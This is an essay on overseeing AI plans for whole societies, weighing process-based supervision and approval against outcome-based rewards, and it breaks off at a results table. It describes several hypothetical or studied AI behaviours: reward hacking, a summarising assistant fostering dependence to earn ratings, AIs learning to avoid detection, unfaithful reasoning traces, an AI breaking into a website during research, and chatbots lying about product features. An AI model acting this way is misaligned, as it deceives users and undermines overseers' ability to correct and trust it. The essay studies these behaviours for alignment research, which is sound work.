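# Judging an AI's plans for society by their stated reasons rather than by their results

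## What it means to judge an AI's plan for society before it is carried out

Judging an AI by its stated reasons is a proposed rule for overseeing advanced artificial intelligence. It applies to society-wide interventions, which aim to change how a whole population lives, decides or governs itself, with effects that unfold over years. The AI submits a plan, and an overseer approves or rejects it before anyone acts on it. The overseer may be one official, a public body or a team with its own AI tools. The decision is based on the written justification, how open the plan is to inspection, and the effects that people can reasonably foresee. The AI earns no reward for what happens afterwards.

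It is unusual to judge something important before seeing its results. People mostly trust a surgeon or a pension fund on its record. But the results of a plan for a whole country come late and are hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in those years, and no one can observe what would have happened without the plan. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, listed policy among the tasks for which gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". By the time an overseer learns that a plan was bad, the population has lived through it. An overseer who decides earlier has only the AI's words and forecasts to go on, and the AI may be better at producing them than the overseer is at checking them.

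### An invented example

This example and its figures are invented. An AI advises the government of a country of 50 million people. It proposes a free public assistant, phased in over ten years, that would summarise political disputes for every citizen. In the pension debate, for instance, the assistant would set out what each side claims, which figures both accept, and where they disagree. The AI's stated reason is that this would improve public reasoning. It predicts that the share of wrong answers citizens give to pollsters' factual questions about public affairs will fall from 40% today to 30% five years into the plan.

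The plan does not mention that citizens may come to depend on the assistant's framing of disputes, lose the habit of working out for themselves what a dispute is about, and rate the assistant highly for that reason. The forecast could still come true, because a person who merely repeats the assistant's summary can answer the pollster's question correctly.

An overseer can partly check the forecast before the plan is carried out. If the rollout is even, 25 million people, half the country, will have the assistant at year five. If the forecast covers everyone and people without the assistant still get 40% wrong, the error rate among users must fall to 20% for the national rate to reach 30%. Halving the error rate among users is a much bolder claim than the ten-point fall in the forecast, and the overseer can ask what supports it. But the overseer can't tell from arithmetic whether the AI foresaw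 the dependence and left it out.

The worry about dependence is plausible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the philosopher William MacAskill described people without strong views letting AI advisers guide them and trusting those advisers more over the years, until AI decision-makers with wide discretion control large parts of society. This is one person's expectation, not a measurement, but an overseer who had never considered it would be judging the plan badly.

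Governments in late 2026 are still some way from this. They use language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, mostly to sort, draft and check text. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that British officials put more than 50,000 consultation responses on water reform through an in-house tool. The government said the tool grouped them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. New Zealand's law-drafting office has tried using AI for first drafts of explanatory notes. American governments have moved closer to letting models write the rules themselves. *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* (McQue) describes a reported federal plan to draft transport regulations with Google's Gemini. It also describes an order by Glenn Youngkin, as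 governor of Virginia, that all state agencies use one company's AI in a drive to cut regulation by a third. In Congress, staff draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and congressional lawyers complain that fixing the drafts takes longer than writing them, according to *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026). *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026), citing Politico, describes the lawyers' office, the House Office of Legislative Counsel, as swamped with error-riddled drafts. In each of these cases people chose the goal and the model did some of the work. That office is the nearest thing to the invented example, because its lawyers check proposals written by machines.

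### Leaving the destination open

To decide whether the assistant is a good idea, an overseer would seem to need a view of what it is good for, and so of what kind of society the country should become, which nobody has settled. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that people should act as if they had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake. MacAskill's evidence is that each past generation felt sure of its utopia, and its descendants found the errors obvious.

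*Viatopia* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". It compares society to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but do know to climb to higher ground and look around. *Better Futures* defines a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, which is what humanity would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile. Nobody can measure either value, so the 90% threshold fixes the meaning of the term but gives an overseer nothing to check a plan against.

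MacAskill also rejects the opposite policy, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time without considering the big picture. He argues that the arrival of AI far beyond human ability would bring many huge problems at once, that a society would need some way to rank them, and that going problem by problem could mean choosing short-term gains that make the long term worse. In the public assistant example, a government working this way would accept the ten-point drop in the misperception rate without looking further.

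He replaces the destination with a list of things worth having wherever a society is heading. Some are plain resources, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. Others help a society steer: many futures stay possible, people have the ability and motive to reflect on their values, and better arguments win out over time. He calls the list provisional.

*Viatopia* contains no rule for approving an AI's plans, so applying it to them requires an inference, though a short one. If the destination is open, an overseer cannot reject a plan for leading to the wrong place and can only judge the step it proposes. The overseer can ask whether that step keeps options open, a test that comes straight from MacAskill's list. The overseer can also ask whether people can reverse the step, since they may be wrong about where they are going, and whether someone can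 explain it to those who will live under it, since the public would otherwise have nothing to deliberate about.

The plan for the assistant is easy to explain in a paragraph. It is harder to reverse than it looks. The government can switch off the servers in an afternoon, but after ten years that would not bring back the newspapers that closed or the habit of arguing about politics from scratch. The plan could also both widen and narrow citizens' options. Citizens with better facts can consider more futures, but if they all receive their disputes in one system's framing, they may consider fewer, even though no one has forbidden any.

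An overseer who aims for viatopia doesn't need to know the ideal society, but still has to make value judgements when applying these tests. MacAskill's list includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures of a viatopia. A plan to entrench strong protections for free debate, for example, would provide that stability by being hard to reverse, and so would fail the test of reversal. Rejecting a plan can also do harm. If the assistant would have worked as promised, rejecting it means years of worse public reasoning, which also closes off some futures.

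### Rewards, traces and rationales

The rest of the vocabulary comes from AI training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a score called a reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In outcome-based supervision, the score depends on measured results, while in process-based supervision it depends only on how the system reasons or what it proposes.

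Either kind of score can go wrong through reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as an agent achieving a high reward in a way its designer would not want if the designer understood it. An everyday example from the paper is a chatbot that tells users what they like to hear because users rate it higher for doing so. The paper also distinguishes two types of reward hacking, a distinction that matters for plans that run over years. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high reward and none is enough alone.

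Suppose developers train the invented assistant on citizens' ratings. A flattering summary that earns top marks is a single-step hack. In a multi-step hack, the assistant might spend months writing summaries that subtly discourage readers from using other sources, then earn high ratings from readers who have nothing to compare it with. A rater in year four would see only that the service was popular. Farquhar and colleagues point out that early steps can make later evaluations less reliable, which is one reason such strategies can be much harder to detect.

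Two kinds of text may accompany a plan. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is what a model writes while working towards an answer. A stated rationale is the written justification that the AI submits with the plan for the overseer to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two may differ. Developers of current reasoning models generally reward the final answer and not the trace, so training shapes the trace mainly by how well it helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer. A trace may therefore contain things that developers penalise in finished outputs, including an intent to misbehave. A rationale is itself a finished output, so it is under pressure to look good from the start.

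In the invented case, the trace might include a remark that people who rely on the summaries will rate them more highly, while the only benefit given in the rationale is better public reasoning. That would be useful to know, but a trace without such a remark would not rule out that this consideration influenced the plan. Korbak and colleagues stress that traces are incomplete and may omit relevant reasoning. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced a decision, and neither the trace nor the rationale is guaranteed to be faithful.

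### Three practices that share a name

"Process-based supervision" now covers three different practices, and evidence for one of them regularly turns up in arguments about another.

The oldest approach is to reward correct reasoning steps in training. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) that models trained on final answers alone solved about as many school maths problems as models trained on worked steps, but at least 12.4% of their correct answers rested on a faulty step, against 3.8% for the best step-based method. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected some 800,000 human marks on individual steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used these to train a grader that picked out correct solutions to 78% of a set of harder problems, well ahead of one trained on final answers,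 but left open whether this would hold outside mathematics. The trend then shifted towards rewarding results. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained its R1-Zero model only on whether its answers and format were correct. It avoided learned graders, whether of steps or of final answers, because they had proved open to reward hacking in large-scale training. The company had tried grading steps early on, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists two further reasons for stopping: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

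In the maths experiments, the people who marked the steps already had the right answer. Uesato's annotators saw a reference solution, and Lightman's saw the correct final answer. The overseer of a public assistant has no correct answer for the year 2036 to check its plans against.

In a different approach, the training reward is approval given in advance, with an overseer grading a proposed action before anyone takes it. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) works this way. Like the maths researchers, Farquhar and colleagues reward individual steps, but they add the restriction that the approval must not draw on observed consequences of the agent's action.

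Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has also proposed a version of process-based supervision, and *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* reports that it took a 7,000-word comment thread to establish what he meant. The AI thinks inside a closed environment, with no internet access and no one to talk to, and then proposes a step. Occasionally, auditors pause everything, grade the proposal, and use the grade to update only the thinking that led to it. The thinking can stay completely opaque, so five hours of brainstorming that nobody can see, followed by a proposal to send a certain email, still counts.

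The "process" here is the AI's proposal, and the reasoning behind it may remain hidden. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* objects that a printed plan is itself the outcome of a hidden process, which makes the label "almost a shell game". This seems right about the label, but it is a weaker objection to the practice. The purpose of the practice is to avoid rewarding an AI for what its actions brought about in the world, and people can withhold that reward whether or not they can see the AI's reasoning.

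Another form of judgment is the approval gate, where an institution reads the stated rationale and decides whether the plan goes ahead. The decision need not be used to train the AI.

Training on approval and the approval gate can each exist without the other. In Karnofsky's version, the auditors review a small fraction of proposals and the rest can go straight into action, so the AI learns from approval even though most of its actions don't need approval beforehand. A ministry could also set up a strict gate for a model whose developers trained it largely on outcomes. This is the likelier arrangement for a government that buys its AI today, because the training of reasoning models relies heavily on outcomes, according to Korbak and colleagues. The rule under discussion requires both. The overseer approves or rejects the public assistant before it starts, and the results of the survey in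 year five never affect the AI's reward.

Requiring an overseer to approve a plan before it is carried out is different from training an AI on that approval, and some arguments about the rule apply mainly to one practice. Approval is claimed to remove an AI's incentive for hidden long-term strategies, but only when it is used in training, so a ministry that reviews the plans of a model trained on outcomes doesn't get this benefit. The fear that AIs will learn to persuade rather than inform is also mainly about training, although a review that always passes the most convincing of several plans would favor persuasion too. Whether the stated reasons actually produced the plan matters most in review, where the overseer acts on them, and so do the limits of foresight. Both practices are weaker if the overseer cannot follow the plan. The case for judging plans by their reasons, and the rival cases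 for judging by results or by the AI's aims, also apply to both. Step rewards matter mostly because grading a reasoning trace may teach a model to write one that pleases the grader.

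## The case for judging by reasons and plans

Ought argues that sound reasoning can justify trust even where nobody has seen how similar cases turned out. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them in space. Similarly, nobody can observe when the first stone tools were made, but archaeologists accept an estimate of their age because they can follow the reasoning behind it. Iron-bearing minerals preserve the state of the earth's magnetic field, which archaeologists use to date the sediment around the tools. The case for judging an AI's plans by their reasons applies the same argument to policy.

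### Missing results and gamed measures

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* makes two arguments. One is that developers who train AI on results will tend to get systems that beat people at persuasion well before they get systems that are any good at policy. Results come quickly when the task is to keep someone watching videos, win them over in a short conversation or predict the next half hour, but slowly or never for a thirty-year forecast or a change in how a country governs itself. Judging the reasoning would let developers train the policy skills too.

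The other argument is that an AI judged by its results may cheat. Nobody knows how to write down an objective such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on a stand-in measure, which can't fully separate what is good from what seems good. As systems become more capable, Ought expects them to find the easiest ways to raise the measure, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. This prediction is based on incentives and hasn't been tested by experiment, but it requires few assumptions. Suppose the public assistant earns more reward when citizens give pollsters fewer wrong answers. It could learn which questions pollsters ask and drill citizens on those, which is much easier than improving public reasoning.

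Ought illustrates the choice with an AI that advises a business. Developers could train it on returns, so that it learns to make the trades, hires and product launches that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, and give the supervisor AI tools to review them thoroughly. A compromise would be to rely mainly on the supervisor's advance judgement, but use an opaque predictor of long-term returns to pick between options that look about equally good.

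That compromise would tempt governments. An official might judge five versions of the public assistant equally sound and use a predictor of public satisfaction to choose among them. If one version makes citizens more satisfied by making them more dependent, the predictor will favour it, and the official will see no reason to object because all five seemed equally sound.

A supervisor can only judge reasoning that she can follow, so Ought wants developers to break long tasks into short ones that each make sense alone. Its example is someone wondering whether to take iron supplements. The system would clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that weren't and summarise the rest. A person can check any of these steps without waiting to see who gets better. A supervisor could divide the plan for the public assistant in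 the same way, asking which facts citizens get wrong, whether a clear summary would have corrected them, and what happened to people who relied on earlier summary services. Some of the links in this reasoning would be much weaker than the archaeologist's, because scientists have long studied how minerals record the earth's magnetism, but nobody has tested how a national summary service affects the habit of arguing about politics.

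Ought admits that computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems, which end-to-end systems then replaced. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve a final score, so the parts stop meaning anything on their own. Ought accepts that this training would nearly always produce a better system, "at least according to any one metric". It thinks a world of process-based systems could sustain itself, because such systems would reject changes that made them harder to understand, but it concedes that this equilibrium looks much narrower than the one based on results.

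The qualification "according to any one metric" matters a great deal for society-wide interventions. End-to-end training beat other methods in fields where researchers agreed on a score and could compute it millions of times. A government has no such score for the health of public debate, so the main advantage of training on results matters less there. Ought's hope is limited too. It expects people to switch to judging the process for the most important uses if early advanced systems cause trouble and someone has already worked out how to make the switch.

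### Rating actions instead of futures

According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Karnofsky says he took the idea of process-based supervision mainly from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano had proposed an “approval-directed agent”, which estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead predicts what each action leads to and chooses the one with the best result. In chess, an approval-directed agent plays the moves its overseer would think are good, even when other moves would win.

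The agent picks the action a with the highest expected rating E[R(a)], where R(a) is the rating the overseer would give that action. The rating scale therefore affects what the agent does. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the AI drives across.

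Ratings that reflect the stakes fix this. Suppose the detour gets 0.995 in either case, because it is only a nuisance, while driving gets 1 if the bridge is sound and 0 if it collapses. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI now takes the detour. A committee that answers only yes or no uses the first kind of scale. An AI trained on its verdicts learns to propose the plan most likely to get a yes, regardless of how terrible that plan would be in the cases where the answer should have been no.

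Christiano's main claim is that rating actions is far easier for an overseer than rating futures. Rating an entire future might mean evaluating billions of years of history and worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. That would take extreme reflection, including settling what kind of society people want to live in. To rate an action well enough to guide an AI, the overseer needs to know only what the AI knows. Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can rate the choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence and at least as much time to think as the AI has.

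An approval-directed AI suits a society that hasn't decided what it should become, because the AI needs no description of the ideal country. When something unforeseen happens, it does what the overseer would approve of then, so the overseer can change her mind. Christiano also expects mistakes in the setup to do less damage than they would with a goal-directed AI. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the error from people who would correct it, but if an approval-directed AI's overseer is apathetic, the AI does apathetic work. People should soon notice this unless the overseer has approved of hiding it.

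The drawback is that an action has to look good to both the AI and its overseer, so the AI's decisions are only as good as the weaker judge's. The AI could know an enormous amount, so Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer alongside it, with other AI systems helping her understand what it understands. Even if this fails, his claim that actions are easier to rate than futures seems right, but rating actions could still be too hard.

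### A more modest aim

Karnofsky (2022) claims less for his version. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* considers an invented company, Magma, that is about to build extremely powerful AI. One tool Karnofsky suggests is to set tasks of the form "produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans" and never simply "accomplish X". An AI trained to accomplish X can earn reward by manipulating anything that affects how well X seems to have gone, and humans can't see much of that. An AI trained on its plans can gain from manipulation only by influencing one fairly simple event, when a person reads the plan and approves it.

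In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky gives Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, more detail about the occasional audits that train the AI. The auditors have the AI generate several alternative steps and question it closely about its reasoning. Without knowing how any of the steps would turn out, they then make a gradient update, a small adjustment to the model that makes the kind of step they like best more likely. The AI may still have plenty of room to misbehave, but the auditors are "never giving gradient updates toward doing the dastardly stuff".

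Byrnes distinguished two ways an AI could come to do something harmful, such as stealing money for its employer. In the first, the AI does it a little, by accident or clumsily, gets a better result, earns a reward and does it more boldly next time. In the second, the AI has somehow already formed the aim and waits for a chance to act on it. Karnofsky's method targets the gradual case. He thinks the other case is less likely when training never rewards harmful behaviour, but he doesn't claim to have ruled it out. He says the worst thing the method directly rewards is work that looks better to people than it is.

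Byrnes also found that auditors can reward misconduct even if they never look at results. Suppose an AI with unrestricted internet access has to propose a first step towards cheaper laser sensors for cars. While researching, it breaks into a website, reads a textbook it should have paid for and so proposes a better step. The auditors grade the proposal highly, which rewards the break-in. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* therefore treats the closed environment as essential to the method, although the AI may use a stored copy of the internet there. With that condition, Byrnes accepts that the method solves the gradual problem.

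For a government, this would mean that the AI drafting the plan for the public assistant could not run trials on citizens, lobby ministers or talk to journalists while it drafts. Any of these activities could improve the plan's chances, and a high grade for the plan would then reward the AI for them.

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky contrasts an AI trained to write whatever code a particular person would write with one trained to write whatever code achieves a goal. He guesses that the goal-driven AI will get more done in a competitive world, but hopes that the safer, more limited one will be good enough to help make its successors safe.

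### One country and no second run

All three proposals concern AI in general, but the case for judging by reasons and plans is stronger when the plan is for a whole society, as the public assistant shows.

The plan's first meaningful result, the survey, comes in year five. By then the government will probably have replaced the model that wrote the plan several times, so a reward based on the survey would arrive too late to train that model. The survey would also be only one result, which is weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI's plans are either all sound or all unsound, and that sound plans meet their forecasts 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%, since recessions, elections and luck also affect the results. An overseer who starts out undecided and sees one forecast come true should be 60% confident that the AI's plans are sound. To be 95% confident, she would need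 to see eight more successes than failures. With five-year plans carried out one after another, that would take at least forty years.

A model trained on results also needs some bad ones, because it learns to avoid harmful plans by being penalised for them. Bad results are harmless in a game or a maths problem, but they do real damage when the plan is for a country.

Correcting an AI's behavior long after the fact can also teach its successor the wrong lesson. Suppose the assistant has been steering people's answers to the survey, the government discovers this in year nine, and developers train the next model to avoid whatever the old one did. The new model might learn not to interfere with surveys, or it might just as easily learn not to interfere in ways that people discover within nine years. Both lessons fit the training data, and the second produces a model that plans further ahead to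 avoid detection. An AI whose reward doesn't depend on surveys would not learn such a lesson from them.

Choosing an outcome measure would also settle what counts as a good society, which the country meant to leave open. If the government rewards the AI for reducing wrong answers to pollsters, the AI's goal becomes a society that answers pollsters correctly, whether or not anyone chose that goal. A government could combine several measures, but it would have to give each a weight, and the weights would amount to a view of the good society. Approving plans in advance also requires value judgements, but overseers can make them one plan at a time and judge differently as they learn more.

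The strongest reason is that an intervention can change the people who later judge it.

 

Suppose that in year five the government asks everyone whether to keep the assistant. Seventy percent say yes, including 90% of the 25 million people who have it and 50% of the 25 million who don't. The gap between the groups suggests that using the assistant changes people's opinion of it. Users may have come to see its value, or they may have lost the habits that would have let them notice what was missing, and either change could produce the same 90%. By year ten everyone has the assistant, so there is no longer a group without it to compare them with.

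An overseer who decides before the rollout is judging on behalf of people whom the assistant has not yet changed. That is no general reason to prefer her verdict to a later one. Schools change people too, and most educated adults are glad of it and can judge its value better than they could as children. But later approval is weak evidence for a plan that helped to produce it, so someone should ask beforehand how the plan would change the people who will judge it.

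### Reasons owed to the public

Another argument holds that people are owed reasons even when the decision is good. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar observes that secret, complex and inscrutable computer systems increasingly create new power relations and intensify old ones. He argues that such power is generally morally permissible only if those who hold it have proper authority and use it through legitimate procedures. Both conditions depend on what he calls a publicity requirement, which is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the conditions are met.

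His argument belongs to the tradition of public reason, associated above all with John Rawls, which holds that people who exercise political power over others owe them a justification they could reasonably accept. A good result can't provide that justification after the fact, because even if the public assistant worked very well, citizens would still have spent ten years under an arrangement they had no way to assess.

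In an example from Karnofsky, an AI designs a better solar panel and gives factory workers instructions that nobody understands. When asked why the instructions will work, it replies that it has been right about such things before. In another version, it teaches engineers enough that they can work out and explain the rest themselves. Many people would accept the AI's track record as justification for a solar panel, since they can measure the panel's output and return it. But that record, however good, would not meet Lazar's requirement if it were the whole justification for changing how a country conducts its politics.

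An overseer's approval is not enough to meet the requirement. Citizens cannot assess a rationale that only a ministry reads, so the government would have to publish it, along with its own reasons for accepting the plan. The argument also supports only the approval gate. It has no bearing on whether developers train the AI on approval, because a model trained entirely on results could still give citizens a full explanation of a plan.

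Some philosophers reject the premise, holding that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary observers can't tell that it is. Lazar's "in general" also allows exceptions. One might be an emergency plan that saved many lives but was adopted for reasons few people could follow. The public assistant isn't an emergency measure, and it exists to help citizens reason about public affairs, so introducing it for reasons they couldn't examine would be odd.

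### How people judge decisions and answer for them

Psychologists have found that people are bad at ignoring results even when they want to. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies in which undergraduates judged other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. In one case, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. In some versions the patient recovers, and in others he dies. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the ending was no evidence of the quality of the choice. They still rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when things went well. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

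This supports judging a plan before its results are in, since overseers can't be swayed by results they don't know. But the experiments remove the best reason for caring about outcomes, which is that a judge outside the laboratory rarely knows everything the decision-maker knew, so a disaster may be a sign that someone overlooked something. If the public assistant failed badly, it would be reasonable to suspect that the original analysis was poor, but not to treat the failure as proof.

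Researchers have also studied how people behave when they know in advance that they will have to answer for their reasoning or for their results. The subjects were people, not AIs, so the findings apply most directly to the officials who approve plans. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, participants who had to answer for how they made decisions put less additional money into a failing investment than those who had to answer for results. An official who approved the assistant and now sees it going wrong would face a similar temptation to keep spending.

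Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy and is more interested in the process than in a particular outcome. They must also not know the audience's views, because people tend to drift towards what they know the audience thinks. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

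The condition about unknown views is hard to meet under this rule. A minister's officials usually know what the minister wants, and an AI trained on an overseer's approval is trained to predict what the overseer will like. If the findings about people apply to AIs at all, the overseer should keep her preferences about a particular plan to herself until the AI has submitted its reasons, which is difficult over hundreds of plans.

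In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), Shefali Patil, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers describe a trade-off. Answering for process encourages people to follow their group's norms, which risks mindless conformity, while answering for results encourages them to depart from those norms, which risks reckless deviation. Following a norm is sensible when the norm is good, but there may be no good norm for a kind of plan that no government has tried before. Officials could then approve a bad plan because its paperwork resembles that of earlier plans.

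The evidence least favourable to the rule comes from a forecasting tournament that the same three researchers ran with Welton Chang and Pavel Atanasov, also published in 2017. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither over ten months. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for process were better at sharing knowledge that helped others predict well, and those who answered for both got some of each benefit. But the forecasters could learn from their errors because the tournament's questions resolved within months, whereas an official who approves a ten-year plan mostly can't.

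A government could still use the finding without rewarding the AI for results. It could ask its officials to attach short-term forecasts to every plan they approve, such as how many people will stop reading a newspaper in the assistant's first year, and then score the officials on their accuracy. But officials who learn from those scores will approve different plans next time, so if their approval is used to train the AI, the results of its earlier plans will indirectly affect its reward. To prevent this, the government would need one group of officials to make and score the forecasts and another group, who never see the scores, to grade the AI's plans for training.

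## The case for judging by results, and the case for examining the AI's aims

Hiding the forecast scores from the officials who grade an AI's plans protects the AI's incentives, but it also leaves the officials' beliefs uncorrected. Suppose they wrongly believe that clear summaries make people reason better. They will keep approving plans that rest on this belief, and training will keep teaching the AI to write such plans. Reading the plans more carefully wouldn't help, because they follow logically from the mistake. Some people therefore hold that overseers have to judge by results. Others think neither reasons nor results are enough if the AI has the wrong aims.

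### Popper's argument for small steps

Karl Popper (1902–1994) based his politics on his account of science. He held that all knowledge, including knowledge of society, is conjectural, and that people improve it by testing theories and discarding those that fail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted governments to make policy in the same way. He called this piecemeal social engineering, and wrote that the piecemeal engineer "knows that we can learn only from our mistakes". A government using this method picks a concrete problem such as unemployment, changes one institution, watches what happens and adjusts.

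Popper criticized utopian engineering, which remodels a whole society according to a blueprint. Society is too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to foresee the full effects of a large change. Larger changes bring larger surprises, and the planners end up improvising. When people don't behave as the blueprint requires, the planners try to change them. That takes enormous power, and rulers with that much power tend to silence the critics who could have told them what was going wrong. Even honest planners would learn little, because when many institutions change at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect.

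This argument counts against the public assistant no matter who proposed the assistant. The assistant would affect newspapers, schools and political parties all at once, so its results would be ambiguous as well as late. Defenders of approval in advance see this as a reason to judge the plan's rationale. A follower of Popper would consider it a fault in the plan and ask for a smaller one that people could learn from.

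Popper also argued that nobody can forecast the general course of history, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will discover later. This is a reason to distrust a rationale whose main benefits come in year ten, when citizens may be using technology that the overseer has never heard of. It is a weaker reason to distrust a five-year forecast of survey answers, which the argument doesn't rule out.

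Anyone who judges by results has to choose which results to measure, and that choice seems to settle in advance what a good society is. Popper's answer was to focus on harm, because he thought people who disagree about happiness can still recognise poverty, war and disease, and agree to reduce them. That works for many policies but less well for the assistant, because dependence on a pleasant and accurate service isn't a form of misery, and the people who depend on it may never complain.

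In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) defends Popper's ideal of an open society but accepts only part of his argument against planning. Popper claimed that planners cannot have the knowledge they need for large-scale change because they have too little experience of it. Alexander points out that this would show only that nobody had tried hard enough, but thinks Popper's conclusion is probably right anyway, because Soviet planners did try. If their plan called for 1,000 coffins in a district where only 800 people died, workers still had to make all 1,000. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that chandeliers were getting so heavy that they might pull out of the ceiling. Planners had been measuring success by the amount of raw material used, and the easiest way to use more was to make everything bigger.

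The chandeliers are awkward for defenders of results too. The Soviet planners were judging by results, but the result they had chosen was tonnage.

Alexander's main objection is that Popper offers a false choice between fixing problems one at a time and rebuilding everything. Many problems are linked, so a solution to one makes another better or worse. He compares policies to positions in a mountain range, where height stands for how well a society is doing. A walker who only steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher peak is across the valley. Alexander wants governments to work on linked problems together, without trying to remake all of society.

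MacAskill has a similar complaint about piecemeal reform, and it shows a weakness in relying on results. The assistant might be useful only if schools also taught pupils to question its summaries. Introducing it alone would then produce a discouraging result and lead people to abandon a good idea. Changing the schools as well would test the idea fairly but make the result harder to interpret.

### A known target

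One objection to Ought's proposal is that a system made of many understandable steps may be harder to predict than one trained towards a known result. People who know which outcome a machine-learning system was optimised for, and in what environment, may be able to predict its behaviour and failures quite well. An equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code could be much more confusing. Both could fail badly on inputs designed to break them, but engineers can probably automate the search for such inputs more easily with the trained system. If so, people with limited time for supervision should spend it on specifying the outcome better.

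The example of the assistant partly supports this. Anyone who knows that it is rewarded according to the pollsters' error rate can guess that it may drill citizens on the pollsters' questions. It would be harder to guess the outcome of a plan with 400 steps, each of which looked sensible to the official who read it. But it is easier to predict that a system will game its measure than to predict how. The prediction also depends on the system working in conditions like those it was trained in, and a national assistant would change those conditions by changing its users. The objection is weaker against Karnofsky's version, which doesn't require the AI's thinking to consist of understandable steps.

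### Simulated results

An overseer who can't wait for results could simulate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with chatbots that advise customers. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give as soon as a conversation ends. These ratings depend on what people expect to happen next, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making someone too optimistic about a purchase.

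Let U be the total benefit the customer actually gets in the period after the conversation. A rating given straight away reflects the expected value of U based on the customer's beliefs at that point. A hindsight rating uses the expected value of U according to a separate world model, a system that predicts what will happen and need not have seen the conversation. Exaggerating a television's virtues raises the customer's expectation of U but not the world model's.

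In the main experiments, a chatbot had a table listing the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer could learn the features only by asking. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product that didn't meet a stated requirement scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when £400 would have done scored 0.8. Liang and colleagues built similar tasks for restaurants and university courses. Training used a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of human raters. It played the customer, predicted the outcomes and compared the conversations, producing 11,000 comparisons for each task.

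When the simulated customers rated conversations immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their true benefit fell below zero. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings admitted that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half the people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Buyers later learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

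| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

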